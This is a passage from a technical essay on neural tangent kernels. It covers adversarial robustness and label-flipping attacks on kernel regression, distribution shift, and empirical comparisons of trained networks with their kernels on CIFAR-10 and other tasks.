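Robustness can mean at least three things: that predictions stay accurate when someone makes the most damaging small change to a test input, when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, or when someone has tampered with the training data. For small changes to an input, kernel regression has an exact formula, but it holds for one training set at a time. For a change of distribution, there is a formula for the average error, like the one for ordinary test error but with one extra matrix. For changed labels, the prediction formula is enough because it is linear in the labels. None of these formulas gives the worst-case error averaged over training sets, which would be the most useful quantity to know.

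### The gradient of the prediction

The weights α = (K + δI)⁻¹y don't depend on the test input x, so differentiating the prediction with respect to x affects only the kernel values:

∇f̂(x) = ∇k(x, X) (K + δI)⁻¹ y

The gradient contains the same inverse as the prediction, so it is just as closely tied to the particular dataset.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that an otherwise accurate classifier gets it wrong. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the classifier outputs the sign of f̂(x), and the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To first order, the most damaging change is

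x̃ = x − yε sign(∇f̂(x))

which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that pushes the output towards the wrong label. The output then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that sum has 3,072 terms. If each derivative is 0.02 and ε is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the output changes by 1.9, enough to turn a confident +1 into −0.9. Moving each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the output by only about 0.03.

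Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, computed this attack from the NTK and used it against trained networks. The attack requires the architecture and the training data, but not the network's weights or a trained substitute network. The targets were ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units, trained with a small learning rate on MNIST and on cars versus planes from CIFAR-10. The NTK's gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the networks' own gradients throughout training. The kernel attack reduced accuracy about as much as an attack computed from the network's weights. On cars versus planes, both attacks reduced accuracy to 0% by the end of training.

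Comparing gradients is a stronger test of the kernel correspondence than comparing predictions, since two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different gradients. The agreement also helps explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another, since networks with different random starting weights all had gradients close to the kernel's. But these were shallow networks chosen to be near the kernel regime, so the results don't show that the attack works on networks trained in the usual way.

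### Robust and fragile eigenvectors

The gradient splits into one part for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. With the eigenvalues μ_i, unit eigenvectors u_i and label components γ_i from the first section, the prediction without a ridge is a sum of functions

f_i(x) = (γ_i/μ_i) k(x, X) u_i

and its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Dividing by a small μ_i can make a gradient large. For example, put two training inputs on a line and use a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1. If the inputs are 1.18 apart, their similarity is 0.5. With labels 1 and −1, which lie along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue, the slope halfway between the inputs is 2.0 in size. With labels 1 and 1 it is zero. If the inputs are so close that their similarity is 0.9, the slope for opposite labels rises to 4.5. A ridge of 0.5 halves the slope of 2.0, just as it halved the fitted values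 in the first section.

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each f_i as a separate classifier. They called it useful if it beat guessing on held-out images. They measured its robustness by its accuracy after an attack aimed at that function alone, and counted any accuracy clearly above zero as robust, which is a low standard.

The functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust on both datasets, for several fully connected and convolutional kernels. Some were easy to interpret. On the cars and planes, the fourth function seemed to represent the main colour of the image and the fifth horizontal edges. Many functions with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label well on clean images but failed under attack, and their gradients looked like noise. Since gradient descent fits the components with large eigenvalues first, a network in the kernel regime learns mostly robust functions early and adds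 fragile ones later. This is a simple explanation of why accuracy on clean images can keep rising while robustness falls.

To improve robustness, Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the functions by robustness and built new kernels from only the top-ranked ones. On cars versus planes, this gained some robustness, and an intermediate number of functions worked best. On MNIST with all ten digits, no selection gave both useful accuracy and robustness. Selecting robust functions may fail because a sum of robust functions is not necessarily robust. Each function can keep its sign under its own worst attack while the sum changes sign under a different attack.

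### Why a small average error is not enough

The average test error is insensitive to how fast the error varies between neighbouring inputs, and an attacker exploits exactly that.

On a sphere in three dimensions, a spherical harmonic of degree k with average square 1 has a mean squared gradient of k(k + 1). A linear function of this size therefore has a mean squared gradient of 2. Now move 1% of its variance into a harmonic of degree 20. The squared difference between the old and new functions is only about 0.01, but the mean squared gradient becomes

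0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 420 ≈ 6.2

With degree 100 in place of degree 20, it would be about 103. So a small test error puts no limit on the gradient.

In d dimensions the factor is k(k + d − 2), and the same change has a weaker effect when d is large. For d = 784, moving 1% of the variance from degree 1 to degree 20 raises the mean squared gradient from 783 to about 936, an increase of 19%.

Simon and colleagues extended their theory of the average error to this quantity. Their test-error formula comes from the mean and variance of each predicted coefficient, and the mean squared gradient requires nothing else about the regression. Let g_ij be the average of ∇φ_i · ∇φ_j over the data. Then

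E|∇f̂|² = Σ g_ij E[v̂_i v̂_j]

where v̂_i is the i-th coefficient of the prediction. On the sphere, g_ij is zero for i ≠ j. Inserting the means L_i v_i and variances L_i²E/n from the section on average error gives

E|∇f̂|² = Σ g_ii L_i² (v_i² + E/n)

The term E/n is the main threat to robustness, because every eigenfunction picks up some random variation from the training set, and the factor g_ii magnifies this variation most where the eigenfunction varies fastest.

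To see how large this can be, take the sphere in three dimensions and a kernel with eigenvalue 1 on the 3 harmonics of degree 1 and eigenvalue 0.01 on the 41 harmonics of degree 20. The target is one of the linear harmonics, with a mean squared gradient of 2, and there are 20 examples. The formulas give:

| Variance of label noise | Ridge | Squared error against the target | Mean squared gradient |
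|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0004 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1 |

With noisy labels and no ridge, the error is moderate but the mean squared gradient is 16 times the target's. Adding the ridge reduces the error by a factor of 4 and the mean squared gradient by a factor of 10.

Simon and colleagues checked the estimate for linear targets on spheres of increasing dimension, and it matched kernel regression well, especially for many examples and high dimensions. What didn't match was a common intuition. If adversarial examples were an inevitable result of high dimension, one would expect the learned function to have much larger gradients than the target when d is large. It didn't. I would not read much into this, though, because the kernel in the experiment was a cubic polynomial

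 and so contains no harmonics above degree 3. In high dimensions, its predictions can have at most about three times the mean squared gradient of a linear function with the same variance, so the experiment left little room for the effect to appear.

The mean squared gradient is also an average, so it doesn't show where a function is sensitive to small input changes. A function with a few very narrow spikes can be sensitive near them and robust elsewhere.

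### Early stopping and exact fitting

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study the worst case directly. An adversary moves the test input x by a distance of at most r, and the adversarial risk is the average over training sets and test inputs of

max |f̂(x') − f(x)|², over all x' within distance r of x

The inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with a density bounded above and below, the labels are noisy, and the target has smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives with a finite average square. For s of at least 1, Hou and colleagues prove that the best possible method has a worst-case risk over such targets of order

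r² + n^{−2s/(2s+d)}

The second term is the usual error from having only n examples. The r² term is unavoidable because the target can change by an amount of order r when the input moves by r.

They then prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU network reaches this rate if s is greater than d/2 and gradient descent stops at a time of order n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}. So in this setting, ordinary training is as robust as any method can be, up to a constant factor, if it stops at about that time. But the right stopping time depends on the smoothness of the target, which is usually unknown.

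With Gaussian label noise, if training instead continues until the network fits every label, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nr^d), which grows without limit if nr^d does. Up to a constant, nr^d is the number of training inputs that the adversary can reach. The logarithm arises because the adversary can move the test input onto the reachable training input with the most extreme label error, which the network reproduces exactly. The largest of 100 Gaussian errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9, so the damage grows slowly.

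This attack works only if a training input is within reach, which is rare in high dimensions. In a 10-dimensional cube of side 1, a ball of radius 0.05 has a volume of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, so it takes about 4 × 10¹² evenly spread examples before one is typically within reach. The theorem therefore probably doesn't explain why image classifiers are fragile. Hou and colleagues leave open the case where the dimension grows with n. They cite a 2021 result by Konstantin Donhauser and coauthors that exact fitting can hurt robustness in high-dimensional linear regression, even without noise.

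The two theorems also leave a long gap between the training times they cover. For one-dimensional inputs, s = 1 and 100 examples, the good stopping time is of order 20, while the lower bound applies only after time n⁷ = 10¹⁴. This time is so long because gradient descent can't fit the last bit of noise until it has learned the component with the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix, and that eigenvalue is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs.

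In experiments, Hou and colleagues computed the exact NTK prediction over time on synthetic data in one and five dimensions and on a medical dataset with ten variables. In every case the adversarial risk first fell and then rose. The rise was steep in one dimension, while in the other two cases the risk levelled off at a higher value. The ordinary error followed the same pattern, so part of the rise in adversarial risk is overfitting.

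A kernel from a 2023 paper by Moritz Haas and coauthors shows more clearly that low average error does not guarantee robustness. It adds a small, very narrow Laplace kernel of width n^{−3/d} to the NTK. Regression without a ridge penalty fits each noisy label with a spike, and the n spikes together fill only about 1/n² of the input space. For any smooth target that vanishes near the edge of the cube, the average error goes to zero as n grows. But an adversary can move the input onto a spike, and Hou and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk again grows at least like log(nr^d).

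### Adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to the most damaging version of each training input. For a linear function w · x and changes of length at most ε, the worst squared error on one example is (|w · x_i − y_i| + ε|w|)². Summing over the training set gives

Σ (w · x_i − y_i)² + 2ε|w| Σ |w · x_i − y_i| + nε²|w|²

The last term is an ordinary ridge penalty with δ = nε². Without the middle term, we could set the derivative to zero and solve a linear system, as in the first section. The middle term multiplies a length by a sum of absolute values, which makes the equations nonlinear, so we can't solve them by inverting a matrix. For a nonlinear kernel, even the inner maximum generally has no formula, because the most damaging change to x_i depends on the whole function f.

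For small ε, a first-order approximation is available. Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, start from the fact that the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of its gradient with respect to the input. If θ_0 minimises the ordinary loss, adversarial training therefore moves the weights to about

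θ_0 − εH⁻¹Φ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the ordinary loss, and Φ is the derivative of the average gradient length with respect to the weights. Since θ_0 is a minimum, this shift raises the ordinary loss only by order ε². Deng and colleagues derived a version for kernel regression and tested it with the NTK on random samples of 300 MNIST images. As expected, the approximation improved as ε shrank.

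The formula requires the loss to have a nonzero gradient at every training input. Under squared loss, a model that fits all its labels exactly has zero gradient at those inputs, so the approximation doesn't cover regression without a ridge. The formula also contains a matrix inverse built from the training data, so it is no easier to average over datasets than the original prediction.

In simple linear models, Deng and colleagues could go further and work out what robustness costs in ordinary accuracy. If a target depends on M independent inputs and the model uses m of them, the cost is roughly proportional to

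m · ((M − m)σ_x² + σ²)

where σ_x² is the variance of each input and σ² that of the label noise. With little noise, the cost is highest when the model uses about half of the inputs. Adding inputs to a model can therefore make robustness either more or less expensive.

Exact average results exist in a few high-dimensional limits. In 2020, Adel Javanmard, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Hamed Hassani analysed adversarially trained linear regression with Gaussian inputs. As the number of examples and the dimension grow in proportion, the ordinary and adversarial errors approach fixed values. These can be computed by solving for a few scalars, much as κ replaces the inverse in the average error of kernel regression. In 2022, Hassani and Javanmard extended the approach to networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights. They found that making such a network much larger than the dataset can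 hurt its robustness, even with adversarial training. These results assume random data with a simple distribution and don't cover the NTK of a deep network on photographs.

In a 2025 analysis cited by Hou and colleagues, Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang used the NTK to show that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes wide networks less robust.

In practical networks, the kernel changes during adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once adversarially, and tracked its empirical NTK on a fixed batch of images. In the first few epochs, adversarial training changed the kernel faster and further than normal training did, after which the kernel almost stopped changing. Its overall magnitude ended up orders of magnitude smaller than after normal training, and the 20 largest eigenvalues made up a larger share of it. A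 fixed kernel may therefore describe the later part of adversarial training reasonably well. When Tsilivis and Kempe froze the kernel after 25 or 50 epochs and continued training the linearised model, training didn't collapse but made little further progress.

### Test data from a different distribution

A change in the test distribution is easier to handle because it does not affect what the model learns. The learnabilities L_i and the threshold κ depend only on the training distribution p. The new test distribution changes how the errors are weighted.

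The error of the prediction at x is Σ (v̂_i − v_i) φ_i(x). Under the training distribution the eigenfunctions are orthonormal, so the average square is just the sum of the squared coefficients. Under another distribution q this is no longer true, and we need the overlap matrix

O_ij = ∫ φ_i(x) φ_j(x) q(x) dx

which is the identity when q = p. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the resulting error with the replica method. In the notation used here, the average squared error against the target is

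Σ O_ij (1 − L_i)(1 − L_j) v_i v_j + (E/n) Σ O_ii L_i²

where E is the ordinary test error on noisy labels from the training distribution. The first sum is the part of the target that regression fails to learn on average, and the second is the variation between training sets.

The ordinary formula depends only on the squares v_i², but here the signs also matter, because two missing components can reinforce each other or cancel. Take training inputs spread evenly over a circle, and suppose the part of the target that regression misses is 0.3(√2 cos a) + 0.5(√2 cos 2a). Under the training distribution, this part adds 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 to the error. If all test inputs come from the half of the circle where cos a is positive, the overlap between the two components is 4/(3π) ≈ 0.42, and the contribution rises to 0.47. On the other half, the overlap is −0.42 and the contribution falls to 0.21.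 The second sum is the same on both halves, because every O_ii is still 1.

A shift in the test distribution can reduce the error. Canatar and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They used gradient descent on the error predicted by the formula to find a test distribution over these images with low error, and gradient ascent to find one with high error. The learning curves of NTK regression and of trained networks with 2,000 units per layer agreed with the predictions in both cases.

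The formula can also help choose training data. Optimising the training distribution for 30 examples, with all test images equally likely, favoured typical-looking digits, close to the centre of their class, and lowered the error. But a distribution that is best for a small training set can do worse than a uniform one when there are more examples, presumably because unusual digits matter more once the model has learned the typical ones.

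A linear example shows the same trade-off. Its target depended on 60 of 120 input directions, mostly on the first 40. With fewer than 60 examples, training on inputs that varied only along those 40 directions gave a lower error than training on inputs that varied along all 60. However, the narrower inputs left some error that more data of the same kind could not remove.

These calculations require the eigenvalues, the target coefficients and the exact test distribution, which is rarely known in advance. The number of overlaps grows as the square of the number of eigenfunctions. A more basic limit is that the coefficients v_i describe the target only where training inputs occur. If the test distribution includes inputs that the training distribution never produces, no formula can give the error there without further assumptions about the target.

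### Corrupted training data

If an attacker can change only the labels, the effect on kernel ridge regression is easy to calculate. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the labels,

f̂(x) = Σ w_i y_i, where w = k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹

so flipping the sign of label y_i changes the prediction by −2w_i y_i. To find the worst attack with m flips on a positive prediction, we sort the products w_i y_i and flip the labels with the m largest, skipping any that are negative. If the prediction stays positive, no attack with m flips can change its sign. In the two-point example from the first section, the weights are 0.87 and −0.13 and the prediction is 1.0. Flipping the second label leaves it at 0.73, but flipping the first turns it into −0.73. So the classification is safe from an error in the second label but not from one in the first.

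This guarantee is exact and takes little computation once the inverse is available, but it holds for only one test input at a time. The worst flips for one input may be harmless for another, so finding the one set of flips that damages the most predictions is a combinatorial problem.

It also depends on the squared loss. Lukas Gosch, Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam and colleagues computed guarantees for wide networks trained as classifiers with the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. In the infinite-width limit, such a network becomes a support vector machine with the NTK as its kernel. Its weights α have no closed form, but they satisfy a set of conditions under which each training example has weight zero, has the maximum weight, or lies exactly on the margin.

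The attacker's problem has two levels, because every change to the training data leads to new weights. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues replaced the inner training problem with these conditions and used yes-or-no variables to record which case applies to each example. This turns the attack into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If even the best attack leaves the test prediction correct, the prediction is certified. When the attacker can change the training inputs as well as the labels, the kernel matrix changes too, so the method uses upper and lower bounds on each kernel entry. The resulting guarantees remain valid but can be too pessimistic.

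The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of training examples, and the time to solve such a program can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The experiments therefore used small datasets, mainly graphs in which few nodes had labels. The guarantees apply to the infinitely wide network, and extending them to a finite one requires bounding the difference between the two.

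## How closely do real networks follow their kernels?

How closely a network follows its kernel depends on the architecture and the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, infinite-width kernels predict better than single fully connected networks trained gently, but worse than convolutional networks with pooling. In the image tasks where researchers have measured whole learning curves, convolutional networks also improve faster than infinite-width kernels as data increases, because training changes the networks' kernels to suit the task. Regression with a trained network's kernel can match that network closely, but computing this kernel requires training the network first.

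### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

In 2019, *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* compared convolutional networks with their exact NTKs on the full CIFAR-10 training set. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used squared loss on both sides and left out data augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling signals inside a network). The networks had 1,024 channels per layer. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

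| Layers | Network, no pooling | NTK, no pooling | Network, pooling | NTK, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The kernels win in the shallow rows and the networks in the deep ones. Depth barely affects the kernels beyond four layers, while the network without pooling gains 15 points from it. (The three-layer network without pooling never fitted all its training images, so its row partly compares a finished fit with an unfinished one.)

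*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) looked for the causes by starting with networks trained with a small learning rate and no regularisation, then changing one thing at a time. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. The ranges in the table cover two ways of scaling the weights.

| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | NTK | NNGP |
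|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48% | 58% | 58% | 59% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57–61% | 67–71% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80–81% | 84–85% | 77% | 78% |

Averaging the outputs of 64 networks removes most of the random function that each one keeps from its initial weights. For the fully connected architecture, this closes the gap to the kernel. So a single fully connected network does worse than the kernel mainly because of that randomness, not because it learns something different on average. Networks with pooling already outperform the kernel, and averaging widens their lead, so randomness can't explain that gap.

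Two common training practices also break the correspondence, even at large width. A learning rate above the linear model's stability limit forces the network out of its initial region and into one where the loss surface is less curved. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge on the NTK pulls them towards their initial values. One version of the convolutional network without pooling reached 76% accuracy with weight decay and early stopping, compared with 61% with weight decay alone and 67% for the kernel.

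Part of the difference comes from weight sharing, which makes a convolutional layer's output shift along with the image. Without pooling, this property does not affect the infinite-width prediction. It helped the networks only when they were narrow or when training took them far from the kernel regime.

Better preprocessing greatly improved the kernels' accuracy. Partly equalising the variances of the images along their principal components raised the pooled NNGP kernel from 78.0% to 83.5%, and data augmentation raised it to 84.8%. The best network in the study reached 86.7%. This gap of about two points is small, but accuracy at a single dataset size is weak evidence of how the two would compare with more data.

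### Small datasets

Kernels do especially well when data are scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested them on the UCI collection, a standard set of mostly small tabular datasets. A support vector machine with the NTK beat both the corresponding finite networks and random forests, previously the best method on these datasets. A convolutional NTK also beat a 34-layer residual network by 1 to 3 percentage points when trained on 10 to 640 images from CIFAR-10.

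*Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) similarly found that the NTK gave better results than the other classifiers tested on 90 UCI datasets with 10 to 5,000 examples. Those classifiers included random forests, nearest neighbours and a standard support vector machine.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the NTK does well because its output varies less. This fits the experiment with 64 networks, because a few training examples do little to correct a network's random initial function, which is absent from the kernel prediction.

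### Learning curves

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared learning curves instead of single accuracies. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They trained a convolutional network of the Myrtle type, its empirical NTK at initialisation and its infinite-width NTK with the same optimiser, and scaled the network so that all three would agree at infinite width. In each case the test error fell roughly like n^−β:

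| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |

The last column follows from 2^(1/β). With gaps like these, even a kernel that is ahead on a small dataset eventually falls behind.

The result held under several changes to the set-up. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262, and one three times higher gave 0.333. Training without momentum, on full batches or without early stopping left the exponent between 0.29 and 0.31.

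Since the three models must agree at infinite width, widening the network must eventually increase its error. With 4,000 training images, Vyas and colleagues found that the network's error first fell as width grew, then rose towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The error of the initial empirical NTK approached the same value from above. On a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 training images, they could test widths up to 4,096 channels, and the decline in the network's performance was clearer.

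Vyas and colleagues don't claim that every dataset and architecture behaves this way. But they point to a general condition of the theorems, a width much larger than the number of training examples, and most practical networks are much narrower than that.

### Data drawn from the kernel itself

Liu, Tai and colleagues ran a test in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (January 2025) that should have favoured agreement between networks and their kernels. They drew the target function from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each of the 50 trials had 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates each, and two thirds of the inputs were used for training. The networks had 10,000 units per hidden layer and trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.002.

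The root mean squared error was 0.063 for regression with the true kernel, 0.104 for a Laplace kernel, 0.207 for networks with one hidden layer, and 0.192 for networks with two. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

The random initial function can't explain a gap this large. It is a draw from the NNGP kernel, and the NTK is the sum of that kernel and another. Regression with the NTK therefore predicts the initial function at least as accurately as it predicts the target, so the part it fails to predict is at most 0.063. This part is independent of the kernel's own error, so their squares add, and a fully trained network in the kernel regime would have an error of at most about 0.09. These networks either left the kernel regime or hadn't finished training. Unfinished training is a serious possibility because a small learning rate fits the components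 with small eigenvalues very slowly, and the paper gives no training errors.

Two of their other arguments are weaker. The NNGP kernel predicted about as well as the NTK, which they say should be impossible because the NNGP kernel describes untrained networks. But regression with the NNGP kernel does learn from the labels, since it corresponds to training only the last layer. They also object that a second hidden layer improved the networks but not the kernels. Bietti and Bach proved that depth doesn't change how fast the eigenvalues of these ReLU kernels fall, so we would expect the kernels to have nearly equal errors at both depths.

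In November 2025, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi defended the kernel as a baseline for very large networks in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. As layers are added to an infinitely wide ReLU network, the NTK between any two different inputs of length 1 approaches a quarter of its value for identical inputs. The row k(x, X) is then nearly the same for every new x, so the kernel's prediction is too. They show that the prediction can stay stable and still distinguish inputs if depth grows slowly enough with the size of the dataset and training stops early.

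### Targets that a fixed kernel learns slowly

For some targets, a fixed kernel provably needs far more data than a network. In one example, the inputs x are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a polynomial of degree k in w* · x, where w* is a single unknown direction. The polynomial is scaled to have an average square of 1 and is orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree, so it is a spherical harmonic of degree k.

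The conservation law for learnability limits a kernel's total learnability across orthogonal targets to at most n, the number of training examples. A rotation-invariant kernel has the same learnability for all N(d, k) harmonics of degree k, so its learnability for each one, including the target, is at most n/N(d, k). The average test error is therefore at least (1 − n/N(d, k))².

For d = 100 and k = 3, there are 171,600 harmonics. With 10,000 examples, the error is at least 0.89, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. For fixed k, N(d, k) grows like d^k, so the kernel needs about d^k examples. The target's simplicity doesn't help, because the kernel can't favour w* over any other direction.

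Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Andrea Montanari proved a sharper version in 2019. If n is well above d^k and well below d^{k+1}, kernel ridge regression learns the parts of the target up to degree k and essentially nothing of higher degree.

A network can instead turn its weights towards w*. Consider one hidden unit g(w · x) with |w| = |w*| = 1 and Gaussian inputs, and write m = w · w* for the overlap between the two directions. The Hermite polynomials satisfy

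E[h_j(w · x) h_j(w* · x)] = m^j

If the target has Hermite coefficients a_j and g has coefficients b_j, the correlation between the target and the unit's output is Σ a_j b_j m^j. The pull of gradient descent on m is the derivative of this sum, Σ j a_j b_j m^{j−1}.

A random direction starts with m of about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. If the target has a linear part, the first term of the derivative is a_1 b_1, which doesn't shrink with m, and about d examples are enough to find the direction (ignoring logarithms). If the lowest degree in the target is 3, the first term is 3a_3 b_3 m², which at m = 0.1 is about 33 times smaller for the same coefficients. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath showed in 2021 that a single pass through the data then takes about d² examples, which is still fewer than d³. Once w points along w*, the network only has to fit a curve in one variable,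 and the amount of data needed for that doesn't depend on d.

This route is closed in the kernel regime, where w moves by a vanishing amount and m stays close to its starting value.

Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz studied targets with several relevant coordinates, for inputs of +1 and −1. Their standard example is a staircase:

x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3

When all the first-layer weights are small, only the x_1 term produces a large gradient. The coefficient of x_1x_2 in a unit's output is proportional to w_1w_2, so the gradient on w_2 from that term is proportional to w_1 and becomes large once w_1 has grown. Similarly, the gradient on w_3 from the x_1x_2x_3 term is proportional to w_1w_2, so learning each term makes the next one learnable. In 2022 they proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained outside the kernel regime, can learn such functions from about d examples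 if the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate (with some degenerate exceptions). A rotation-invariant kernel needs about d³ examples for this staircase. If the target is x_1x_2x_3 alone, there are no lower-order terms to learn first, and about d examples are not enough for this kind of training.

The advantage depends on the target having few relevant directions. A general polynomial of degree k has about d^k free coefficients, so no method can learn it from far fewer examples. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2020 that the advantage also shrinks when the relevant directions are the ones along which the inputs vary most, since a kernel already gives those more weight.

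### Features and transfer

Networks also reuse what they have learned, so a network trained on one large task often needs only a little data to adapt to a second. The 2021 Alignment Forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that neither the NTK nor the Gaussian process limit can account for this. In both limits, the functions computed by individual hidden neurons stay the same to leading order during training, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist at random initialisation, which is extremely unlikely.

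For the NTK, the solution for trained networks given earlier shows what transfer amounts to. Suppose the network has already learned a function f_A. Training it on new inputs X with labels y gives

f(x) = f_A(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f_A(X))

The kernel Θ is the same as before the first task, and regression now has to learn the difference between the new target and f_A. If the new target is −f_A, that difference is −2f_A, and the squared error is four times as large as when starting from zero. More generally, if the two targets have the same size and the same correlation ρ along every eigenfunction, the squared error is multiplied by 2 − 2ρ. Starting from the old task then helps only if ρ is above 0.5. Two tasks that both depend on detecting eyes, but in unrelated ways, have a correlation near zero.

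In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth objected that a feature could be a combination of many neurons, which can change even when each neuron's own change vanishes. The post's author conceded that some combinations do change. For example, the combination that weights each neuron by its effect on the output changes as much as the output does. The author also withdrew the claim that the NTK can't transfer at all, saying instead that it transfers the minimal amount possible. But the author replied that almost all other combinations stay fixed, and so does the kernel, which determines what the network can learn next.

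St-Arnaud and colleagues studied the same effect by training a ReLU network with two hidden layers on text and measuring how much the last hidden layer's activations changed. At a width of 10,000, the activation vector moved by 4.9, while the neuron that changed most moved by only 0.10. They conclude that the division into lazy training and feature learning is too simple.

However, a layer can move even if the kernel is frozen. If each of N neurons changes by about 1/√N, the whole vector moves by a distance of order 1, but its initial length is of order √N, so the relative change vanishes as N grows. Their theorem that the inner product of two inputs' activations changes during training is also compatible with a frozen kernel, because that inner product is a sum of N terms, and a change of order 1 vanishes when divided by N. Their measurements don't follow the limit either. At a width of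 30,000, the layer moved by 10.6 and the most-changed neuron by 0.14, but the first number should have levelled off as width increased and the second should have fallen.

Wentworth's other argument was that if the NTK matches the performance of real networks but can't transfer, then transfer must have nothing to do with why networks perform well, which seemed implausible to him. The author answered that the match holds only on simple tasks, and cited a study in which solving the linear system of the empirical NTK did worse than ordinary training by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Wentworth said this moved him moderately towards the author's view. The learning curves that Vyas and colleagues published a year later further support that view.

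Given enough data, the NTK can approximate any reasonable function of a fixed number of inputs, but it may need disproportionately many examples to pick out simple functions. The author offered this as speculation in another exchange, about whether universality means that the NTK already contains every feature it needs. For rotation-invariant kernels, the counting argument above proves the claim.

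In *Kernel Reboot*, Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026) treated a photograph of flowers as a function from pixel coordinates to colours, cut a round hole in it and predicted the missing pixels. Inside the hole, NTK regression had about half the squared error of a small network, but it produced a blur, while the network continued the texture of the flowers. The test used one photograph and a network trained for only 1,000 steps, but it shows that average error can miss structure people care about. For the method to use knowledge from other images, Mallak and colleagues had to learn a shared starting point for the network's weights from those images.

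### The kernel after training

The kernel of a finite network changes during training, and one can recompute it afterward. Regression with this final kernel may approximate the trained network, a conjecture that Lin (2025) calls the "empirical NTK hypothesis" in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*. It has held in several experiments, but nobody knows in general when it does.

The kernel changes in a direction that suits the labels. A common measure of this is the alignment

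yᵀKy / (‖K‖ |y|²)

where ‖K‖ is the root of the sum of the squared entries of K. It equals 1 if K has a single nonzero eigenvalue, with y as the eigenvector. In the two-point example from the first section, the alignment is 0.95 for labels (1, 1) and 0.32 for labels (1, −1). Training a network on the second set of labels would tend to raise the eigenvalue of their eigenvector relative to the other.

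Alexander Atanasov, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan explained in 2021 how regression with the final kernel can be right even though the kernel changed along the way. The simplest case is a linear network f(x) = aᵀWx with very small initial weights and inputs that have equal variance in every direction. Its tangent kernel is

xᵀWᵀWx' + |a|² (x · x')

Early in training, while the error has hardly fallen, W lines up with the direction β of the target (a vector of length 1). After that, the network is f(x) = s(β · x) with a growing number s, and the kernel is

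s [(β · x)(β · x') + x · x']

The expression in brackets no longer changes, and it gives the target direction an eigenvalue twice as large as the others. The error then follows df/dt = −s(t)K(f − y), where K is a fixed matrix and the growing factor s(t) only makes training faster. Training therefore ends at the same solution as regression with the final kernel. This argument holds only if the kernel takes its final shape before the error falls much, and larger initial weights can violate this condition.

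Philip Long found in 2021 that an ordinary network's kernel at the end of training, which he called the after-kernel, performs much better than its initial kernel. Vyas and colleagues confirmed that regression with the after-kernel has nearly the same learning curve as the network, even when they fitted the regression to fresh images. Their regression started from zero, not from the trained network's output, so the match wasn't guaranteed by construction.

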